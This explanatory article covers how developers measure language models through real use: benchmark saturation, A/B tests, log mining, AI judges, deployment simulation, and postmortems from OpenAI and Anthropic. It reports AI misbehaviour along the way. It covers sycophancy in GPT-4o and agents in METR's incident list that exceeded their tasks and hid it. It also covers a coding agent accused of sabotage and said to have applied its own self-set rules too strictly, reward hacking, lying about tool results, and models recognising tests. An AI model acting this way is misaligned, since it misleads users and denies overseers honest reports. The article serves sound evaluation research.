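# User interactions as a benchmark for language models, and the use of AI to grade AI

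## What does it mean to use a model's users as its test?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Companies sell these models as chat assistants, of which ChatGPT is the best known, and as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. People who build or buy a model need to know how well it works, and they have usually relied on benchmarks, which are sets of exam questions or programming problems with an answer key. Benchmark scores are cheap, repeatable and easy to compare, but they measure how well a model does on an exam, and most people use models for other things.

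Developers therefore also look at what happens when people use the model. They count votes and complaints, run experiments on live users, sort through logged conversations, and replay old conversations on new models. They use other language models to do much of the reading. Readers need eight terms to follow these methods.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which an evaluator runs on a model outside any product | 500 algebra problems, one point for each correct final number |
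| Offline evaluation | Any test before or apart from release, with no live users involved | A week before launch, a team checks a new model's answers to 200 medical questions |
| Production traffic | The conversations and agent sessions that real users have with a released model | Someone pastes in a tenancy agreement and asks about the deposit |
| A/B test | An experiment that gives randomly chosen users one of two model versions and compares how they behave | 1% of users get the new version, another 1% keep the old, and the developer compares how many in each group come back |
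| Pairwise vote | A choice between two answers to the same prompt, by a person or a model | A user sees two drafts of one email and picks the left |
| AI judge (also LLM-as-a-judge, grader, autorater) | A model that scores or compares the outputs of other models | A model reads a support chat and marks whether the assistant invented a refund policy |
| Reward model | A model that a developer trains on human preferences to give an answer a score; it serves in training and as an AI judge | After training on 100,000 votes, it gives one apology letter 0.8 and another 0.3 |
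| Human label | A person's verdict on an output, the reference for checking an AI judge | A nurse marks a piece of dosage advice "unsafe" |

### How a static benchmark can mislead

Once the best models all score about the same on a benchmark, it no longer helps anyone choose between them. This is called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduces an index to measure it. The gap between the highest and fifth-highest scores is divided by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. If the result is R, the index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is much smaller than its standard error and close to 0 when the gap is several times larger.

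Suppose the best model scores 92% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 90%. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a benchmark of n questions had only √n, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the comparison. The 10,000 questions therefore count as 100, and the standard error is about 4 points. The 2-point gap between the models is about half of that, so R is about 0.5 and the saturation index is about 0.78, which is "high" because it is above 0.7. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation, and older and smaller benchmarks tended to be more saturated.

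That count depends heavily on the square root. With all 10,000 questions counted, the same two-point gap would be about five standard errors wide and the index would be practically zero. When the team ran that variant, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category, and most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. So some benchmarks are clearly far more saturated than others, but the claim that nearly half are saturated is less certain. Saturation isn't always bad, since on a good test it may mean that the models have mastered the task.

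A separate fault is leakage, in which benchmark questions or their answers get into a model's training data, so that the score partly measures memory. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes this problem in the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, whose programming tasks are drawn from public code repositories. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on one of them, SWE-bench Verified. Cursor sells a coding agent and the post promotes the company's own benchmark, but how leakage works is not in dispute.

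The obvious way to stop vendors from tuning their models to the test prompts is to keep the prompts secret. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a proposal for expert-led evaluation, does this while publishing its standards. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but this is weak evidence against secrecy, because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private and a secret test can saturate without having leaked.

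*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) notes that prompts in prominent benchmarks tend to be formal, resembling standardised tests or technical documentation. Users write less formally. Anthropic's blog post about Cursor, *Working at the frontier*, gives an example from the benchmark that Cursor built to capture real requests, in which the prompt is a stack trace (the list of errors that a crashed program prints) followed by the single word "fix".

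The wording of a problem alone changes how well models do on it. *RealSWE* (2026) tested seven models on programming problems as originally stated and on the same problems rewritten as realistic user requests. All seven solved fewer of the realistic ones. The ranking also changed, with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth to second. The strongest models' scores fell most in absolute terms, and the gap between best and worst shrank from 19.8 to 15.8 percentage points.

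Even if every prompt in a benchmark were realistic, the proportions could be wrong. Suppose a model passes 95% of short questions and 60% of long, messy tasks. A benchmark made up of 90% short questions and 10% messy tasks gives

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%.

If the users' own requests split evenly between the two kinds, the model's success rate in use is

0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5%.

The model is the same in both lines and every individual grade is correct. Fourteen points have gone because of the weights.

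A rival that passes 90% of the short questions and 75% of the messy tasks would score lower than the first model on the benchmark (88.5% to 91.5%) but higher in use (82.5% to 77.5%). The two models tie when short questions make up three quarters of the mix. The first model leads above that share, and the rival leads below it. Buyers can redo the sum with their own weights only if they know the separate scores, and reweighting won't help if the benchmark contains no messy tasks.

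The mix of questions in a test can greatly affect a system's score. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) examined systems that look up documents before answering, and compared machine-written test questions with questions from real users, many of them about class schedules and exam deadlines. The score was the share of questions for which the right source appeared among the top five results. A rule that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the machine-written ones, because real users kept asking for the same few pages. Realistic prompts are therefore not always harder.

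The subject matter is also skewed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations on the consumer product, while programming made up a relatively small share. A model's coding score matters little to most of those users, though it matters a great deal to a software firm.

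Finally, a model may be able to tell when it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had the company's GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as tests or ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations.

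### Five routes from use to measurement

The A/B test comes closest to a laboratory experiment because it assigns users to versions at random. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the model, a conclusion no other route can support. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company runs these tests. After a candidate model passes internal checks, but before its general release, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. Only the developer sees the data. Developers can test parts of a product in the same way. Cursor removed one search tool from its agent and found that the agent did worse on some kinds of work, including questions about large bodies of code.

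Users rate a model and complain about it after its release, without anyone having to design an experiment. They click thumbs up or thumbs down, write to customer support or post screenshots on social media. The developer has the ratings and support messages, while anyone can read the public posts. Users choose whether to respond, so a hundred complaints may reflect a hundred failures or a hundred thousand.

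Outsiders get their best view from public voting sites such as Arena, where visitors put a prompt to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. The site's operator publishes a ranking based on these votes. Visitors can vote on released models and on unreleased ones that developers submit. They are real people with their own prompts, but they come to compare models, which is not quite the same as using one to get something done.

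Log mining means searching the record of production traffic for patterns after a model's release. The developer has the logs and shares only totals with the public. Chatterji and colleagues used this method on a sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. According to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School, software stripped out personal details before language-model classifiers sorted the conversations. No researcher read the messages. OpenAI now does this routinely. For its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), a classifier assigned messages from a 0.1% sample of recently created accounts to 53 task categories. Such counts show what people ask for, but a person or a model must also judge the answers to determine whether people got it.

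The last route, replay, uses past conversations to test a model before its release. Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They cut off a past conversation after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Replies from a large random sample of conversations give a forecast of how the model will behave once it is released. The developer again has the advantage, because the best material is its own recent traffic. In this study, that traffic came from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data for improving models. Outside researchers can get a rougher forecast by replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication.

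Cursor's benchmark combines elements of replay and traditional tests. Cursor traces finished code back to the request that one of its developers typed to the agent, and keeps the pair as a task with a known solution. The tasks come from use, but they stay fixed between updates, so they can become outdated like those in any other fixed test. Cursor updates them every few months.

In four of the five routes, the developer holds most or all of the evidence about its own product. Outsiders can seldom use the underlying data to check a claim that users prefer the new model or that some fault occurs once in 50,000 conversations.

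### Measuring a model by user signals and training it on them

Developers can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to measure a model without changing it, or to train the model to get more thumbs-up. The relevant form of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and an update makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. User ratings can supply one of those signals, either directly or through a reward model.

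Companies often use the same user feedback both to train a model and to test it. For an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also counted thumbs ratings in the A/B tests that helped it decide whether to launch the update. These ratings are convenient for a company because they are already on its servers, cost nothing extra and come from the people it wants to please. It can also use a reward model trained on them directly as an AI judge.

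User ratings stop being an independent test of a model once its developer trains on them. Suppose one version of an assistant gets 80 thumbs-up in every 100 ratings and the next gets 85. The rise is fair evidence that users like the answers better, provided ratings played no part in training. If the developer trained the new version to get thumbs-up, a rise was expected, and it could come from better answers or from flattery. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. Training on one group of users and measuring on another would not distinguish better answers from flattery, because both groups enjoy being agreed with.

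Keeping thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings out of training entirely only partly solves the problem. A company that runs repeated A/B tests and always ships the winner is still selecting for whatever the tests measure, though more slowly than training would. Jain reports that Cursor looks for consistent movement across several signals rather than optimising any one. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because signals that share a bias will still move together.

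### Why models end up doing the grading

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The service had about 700 million weekly users then, and Herald Business' *OpenAI reaches 1 billion users* (2026) reports that it had more than a billion active users a year later, so the volume is probably higher now. A person who spent 30 seconds on each message would read 960 in eight hours, so a company would need about 2,600 people every day to read one message in a thousand at the 2025 rate.

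Volume is only part of the explanation, because people can measure common failures from a sample. A random sample of 2,500 conversations is enough to estimate a common failure rate to within about two percentage points, and a small team can read that many in a week or two. Rare failures require far more reading. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of the company's replay method at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A sample of 2,500 has roughly a 1% chance of containing such a case, and the sample would have to be about 600,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Williams and colleagues analysed some 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. At a minute per conversation, one person would need about eleven working years to read them all, and newer models would need checking long before then. Graders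 running on GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, supplied all the misbehaviour labels.

Real requests also come without an answer key. A script can check an algebra answer against the right number, but it can't measure how well a model carried out the request "fix", because many different repairs might be acceptable. Cursor uses AI graders for that judgment too. Privacy is another reason to use them. People tell chat assistants about their health and their marriages, and a company can more easily defend having software sort those conversations than having its staff read them.

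Human labels are still the reference, but developers collect far fewer of them. People grade a few hundred or a few thousand outputs, the developer checks how often the AI judge agrees with them, and the judge then grades the rest alone. Any mistake the judge makes consistently will affect grades across all the traffic.

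## Which failures came to light only when people used the model?

Companies seldom explain publicly what their tests missed. When they do, it is mostly in postmortems, which are reports on their own failures. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have published several since 2025, mostly after users complained. These are the most detailed accounts available, but each company chose what to disclose.

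### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. For each update, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one candidate model. The April 2025 candidate included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and one of these was the new reward for thumbs-up ratings.

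Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Separate tests can easily miss this, because three changes that each make a model slightly more agreeable may all pass even though the combined model is sycophantic.

OpenAI then reviewed the candidate. The offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI also asks experienced employees to talk to each candidate, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had researchers working on related problems, but none of its launch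 evaluations measured it. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

OpenAI had good test results and a vague warning from some of its testers, and it launched the update because the trial users liked it. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

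The model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), users posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they wrote, and one person said on Reddit that it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

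User metrics had favoured the same model whose failures came to light through user complaints. One reason is that an A/B test only counts reactions, so a thumbs-up from someone whose bad decision the model has just praised counts as much as a thumbs-up for a correct recipe. A screenshot shows the response itself, so people whom the model hasn't flattered can judge it. A short test also mostly records first reactions, and praise that pleases someone at first may become tiresome or harmful within days. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

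OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to its testers. It promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and to let volunteers try some models early. But OpenAI doesn't say how often the testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, which weakens the case for trusting them. If they had been uneasy about every earlier update, the company could have learned very little from their unease about this one.

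OpenAI was still adjusting ChatGPT's tone in October 2026, when it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that in the company's own tests the new version made more factual errors on all six measures than the version from three weeks earlier, though fewer than the August model. Its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on the harder version of that test from 27.2 to 22.8. The update changed length and tone together, so we can't tell from these figures whether removing flattery causes errors. Offline tests can catch a small rise in wrong answers that few users would notice if the answers were brief and pleasant. OpenAI's release note had no comparable figures for the decrease in flattery.

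### Complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026

A model's answers can also get worse without any change to the model itself. In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had deteriorated. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By late August they were so frequent and persistent that the company investigated, and it found three separate bugs in the systems that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them.

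The first was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The error affected some users much more than others, because after one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

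The second bug began on 25 August with a configuration mistake. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that made no sense in context, so a few people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. Others got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third bug affected how Claude picks its words. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software keeps the most probable tokens and draws one at random. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and under some conditions it returned completely wrong results, sometimes dropping the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 hid the fault until late August 2025, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug then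 appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. Its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches a good answer. The small share of faulty requests makes detection harder still. Suppose a fault cuts the success rate on the requests it affects from 80% to 60%. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the overall success rate falls by

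0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points.

A benchmark of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points at that success rate, so nobody could detect the drop. If 16% of requests were affected, the drop would be 3.2 points, which evaluators might well notice, but only if they ran the benchmark on the servers users were reaching.

A fault that affects too few requests for a benchmark to detect can still reach many people and produce many complaints, because each person sends a lot of requests. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 of them would have about a 30% chance of at least one error. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period did have at least one message sent to the wrong server. The match is a coincidence, because the real errors were not independent and their rate changed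 over the month.

Those complaints were confusing because three bugs were producing different symptoms on different platforms, and many users saw nothing wrong. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine server change.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic restricts when and how its engineers can look at users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Most users would presumably want to keep this protection, but it meant that engineers who knew people were unhappy often couldn't examine the conversations they needed to reproduce the fault. A complaint is therefore far more useful to engineers when the conversation is attached. Anthropic said it would build better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy, and would run quality evaluations continuously on the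 systems that serve its users.

Seven months later the company had a similar problem with Claude Code. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on users' complaints in Fortune on 14 April. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the product. Anthropic had begun investigating the reports in early March, but neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems at first.

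The earliest change, on 4 March, reduced how much Claude reasoned by default before answering, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. The company then added notices explaining how to turn the setting back up. Most users left it alone, which someone looking only at the usage data could have mistaken for satisfaction. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

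On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug in Claude Code that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. When a user returned to one, Claude Code was supposed to clear its earlier reasoning once, to save money and time. Instead it did so again at every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

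The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and seen no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April. That offline evaluation could have caught the fault before release if Anthropic had included it in the first round of tests.

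The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in a blog post, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models were not to blame. The faults were in the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and its user. People who said that Claude had become less intelligent had noticed a real decline in the product but misidentified the cause.

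Users' explanations generally deserve less trust than their observations. In November 2026, several developers accused Claude of deliberately sabotaging their machine-learning work. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes one developer who compared a model trained for 24,000 steps under Claude's supervision with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. He also had Gemini audit his other projects and said it had found "active decisions" to slow down his tools. Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, replied on X that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage anything. According to Clubic's *Claude saboterait-il volontairement certaines tâches ?*, Arbus blamed excessive caution, saying that Claude had too strictly applied rules it had set for itself during long sessions.

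One developer's comparison of two training runs can't distinguish sabotage from caution or ordinary incompetence. A confession from the model wouldn't settle it either. Clubic quotes Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, as saying that models readily admit to mistakes when a user presses them, even if their decisions were sound. But Arbus's explanation was also only a social media post, and as of 28 November Cornelißen had found no official statement from Anthropic.

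### The same questions from 800 accounts

Even when everything works as intended, two people may get different answers to the same question, because chat assistants can use saved facts about a user, earlier conversations or search history. Benchmarks are usually "stateless", meaning that the evaluator sends each question to the model separately, without this information.

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared the answers people got through their own chatbot accounts with answers from the same models without any user history. The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through a paid survey site, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants used their own accounts to paste each of 13 prompts into a new chat, then copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked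 for recommendations, such as films or restaurants. Two were questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge, and two came from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgements. To get the answers without user history, the researchers sent the prompts repeatedly to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

One prompt asked for five companies the user might like. Tesla appeared in 93% of the stateless answers and 35% of the answers from users' accounts, and Patagonia in 91% and 37%. Answers to each of the nine recommendation questions varied more in users' accounts on all three measures of variety.

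People with different tastes ought to get different recommendations, so that variation isn't necessarily a failure. Variation on the factual questions is more worrying because they have one right answer. On one of the MMLU questions, users' accounts produced all four possible choices, and across the two questions they produced some wrong answers that the stateless test never had.

Because asking real users to go through a whole benchmark would have cost too much, Wang and colleagues simulated ten users by placing either old conversations or an invented personal profile before each of 514 MMLU questions. A single model's score varied between simulated users by about as much as the 3.7 points that separated the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. The top two models were 0.6 points apart. Gemini consistently scored lower with the simulated users than in any run without a conversation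 history or profile.

The paper's evidence doesn't establish its conclusion that this variation is large enough to completely reorder model rankings. The order changes only if personal history affects some models' scores more than others, and the experiment covered just two models. On 23% of the questions, when old conversations preceded the question, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer that it hadn't given in ten stateless attempts. Ten more stateless attempts would also have produced some new answers by chance, so history may not account for the whole 23%.

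The field study has other limits. The researchers deliberately chose four benchmark questions on which the models already gave inconsistent answers in stateless tests, so the results don't show how much a typical question would be affected. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, only 800 finished. The researchers told ChatGPT users to make sure memory was on and invited them to fill in their personal settings, which probably made the answers more personal than usual. A chat product can also differ from the bare model in its system prompt and other settings, so memory may not explain the whole gap. Both models are now well out of date. The study is good evidence that stateless tests can misrepresent what users see, but it gives only weak evidence of the size of the difference today.

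Wang and colleagues used real accounts but supplied the questions themselves. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), participants brought their own. The researchers had built a tool that writes research reports tailored to the reader, and it had done well on synthetic data. They then asked 21 computer scientists to think aloud while using it for 90 minutes each, with papers and questions from their own work. Interviews like these can't produce precise error rates, but they let users object to things the evaluators hadn't thought to measure.

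### What a list of incidents can establish

Agents can do more damage than chat assistants because they act on files, accounts and other systems. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, collects 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. It scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both were present in 25 cases. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

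One well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen. For example, a single transcript can refute a company's claim that its agent never conceals a mistake. The transcript may also show the step where the agent went wrong, which helps engineers write a test.

A list of incidents can't show how often a failure happens. Thirteen of METR's cases involve Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If they came from 10,000 sessions, the rate would be about one in 770, but if they came from 10 million, it would be about one in 770,000. A company might reasonably withdraw a product at the first rate and keep selling it at the second. Calculating the rate requires the number of sessions in which someone would have found and reported such an incident if it had occurred, which the list doesn't give.

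Comparisons between companies fail for the same reason. METR took 24 cases from public documents and believes most of them happened in real use. Twenty-one of the 24 come from Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's agents may misbehave more often, or Anthropic may publish more about them.

The remaining cases are no more representative. METR took 18 from its own capability evaluations, choosing those it considered most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Companies supplied the other two anonymously. METR also warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. The severity scores need some caution too, because Claude Opus 4.7 helped to assign them and seven of the incidents involved that model.

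Changes in the number of reports over time are also hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, added 109 entries between February and April 2026. Atherton (2026) notes in *AI Incident Roundup* that not all of them describe events from those months. An increase in entries could therefore reflect more work by the archive's editors rather than more AI failures.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Such an investigation could establish why an agent misbehaved, but to learn how often agents misbehave, companies would still have to count all the sessions they searched, including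 those in which nothing went wrong.

### Four kinds of failure that static tests tend to miss

Most of these cases fall into four groups, which call for different remedies.

| Kind of failure | Why a static test tends to miss it | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of memory and personalisation | Each question starts with no user history | Running the test with realistic histories, or in real users' accounts |
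| Failures in long sessions | Most test tasks are short and start afresh | Tasks that last for hours, with interruptions and old sessions that resume |
| Serving faults | Evaluators may test a working copy of the model, and an average can hide a fault in a few requests | Running the same questions continuously on the servers that users reach |
| Behaviour nobody thought to test | No question or scoring rule exists for it | Reading complaints, unscripted conversations with the model, and searching logs for sudden changes |

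The groups overlap. OpenAI found that memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Claude Code's forgetfulness was a software bug that appeared only in long sessions. Sycophancy fits the last group imperfectly, because OpenAI had considered it but had no launch test for it.

Long sessions will probably matter more as companies give agents longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for such tasks exposed failures that pre-release evaluations had missed. It also reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs.

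Once people have found a failure, developers can often write a static test for it. After its 2025 bugs, for example, Anthropic added checks for unexpected characters to its release process. It is harder to notice a behaviour that nobody is looking for, especially when each instance is harmless.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a problem that had not shown up as a drop in test scores. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins in the model's answers asked colleagues to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

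The cause became clearer a few months later, when GPT-5.4 mentioned these creatures even more often. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality that accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. By those figures, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other. OpenAI had used a reward signal to encourage that personality in training. When engineers compared answers to the same problems, they found that the signal tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality, probably partly because the company trained models on text that earlier models had written.

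OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. When employees tried it in Codex, the company's coding agent, they noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress them.

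## Can past conversations predict how a new model will behave?

The flattery, the forgetful coding agent and the goblins all reached users before the developers understood what was wrong. In June 2026, OpenAI published deployment simulation, the replay method meant to find such behaviour earlier. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with what happened after release, so we can say fairly precisely how well the method worked.

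### Five steps from old conversations to a forecast

OpenAI starts with recent conversations from the product in which it plans to release the new model. It picks user messages at random, with equal probability, and keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message. If someone sent six messages about a tax form and the fourth is chosen, the new model gets the first four messages and the old model's replies to the first three.

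The new model then writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product. The simulation stops there, because nobody knows how the user would have responded. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. But the earlier replies all come from the old model, so the method could miss faults that build up over a long session, as Claude Code's forgetfulness did.

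Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't already tracking. The team adds any important ones to its list.

In the fourth step, the team makes the forecast. For each item on the list, it fixes the wording of a grader's instructions so that nobody can adjust them later to make a forecast look better. The forecast is the share of simulated replies that the grader flags. If it flags 20 in 100,000 replies, OpenAI expects a rate of 20 per 100,000 in real use.

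After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model. It checks whether the audit missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether it correctly predicted which known kinds would become more or less common, and how close the predicted rates were. Most safety tests have no such step. A score of 94% on difficult prompts, for example, doesn't predict anything about ordinary use that could be checked later.

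The study covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. About 700,000 of the 1.3 million conversations came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic in March 2026, and about 200,000 came from each earlier model. Eleven of the 20 categories covered disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to be working in the background. OpenAI left out business accounts, its coding agent Codex, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. The rates therefore describe ordinary consumer chat, and a model might behave quite differently when someone uploads a contract.

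### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI compared simulation with its existing "Challenging Prompts", a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In the categories that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

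Thirteen cases are too few to treat the two percentages as stable measures of accuracy, and the two methods gave different answers in only five. Simulation was right in all five, but three of these concerned extremism, where Challenging Prompts predicted no change because no model had failed any of the prompts. Simulation's advantage in those three cases is real, since a random sample of traffic can still detect a behaviour after every model passes the difficult test for it.

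Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast was 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a high correlation is easier to get when rates vary widely, and these ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000. A forecaster who knew roughly which behaviors are common and which are rare, such as that ChatGPT invents facts far more often than it praises extremists, would also get a high correlation.

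A fairer comparison is with the simplest forecast, that nothing will change. The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools (misreporting or inventing their results) | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
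| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

To compare the two forecasts, Williams and colleagues scored each by how surprising it made the outcome. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N real replies, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. Simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse than that of the no-change forecast. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if neither method were better, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to simulation about two times in three. The study therefore gives no evidence that simulation is more accurate overall than assuming last time's rate.

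This score gives more weight to common behaviours, so a few categories largely determine the average. Simulation lost because of two of them, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and would have lost by much more if it hadn't done well at predicting lying about tools.

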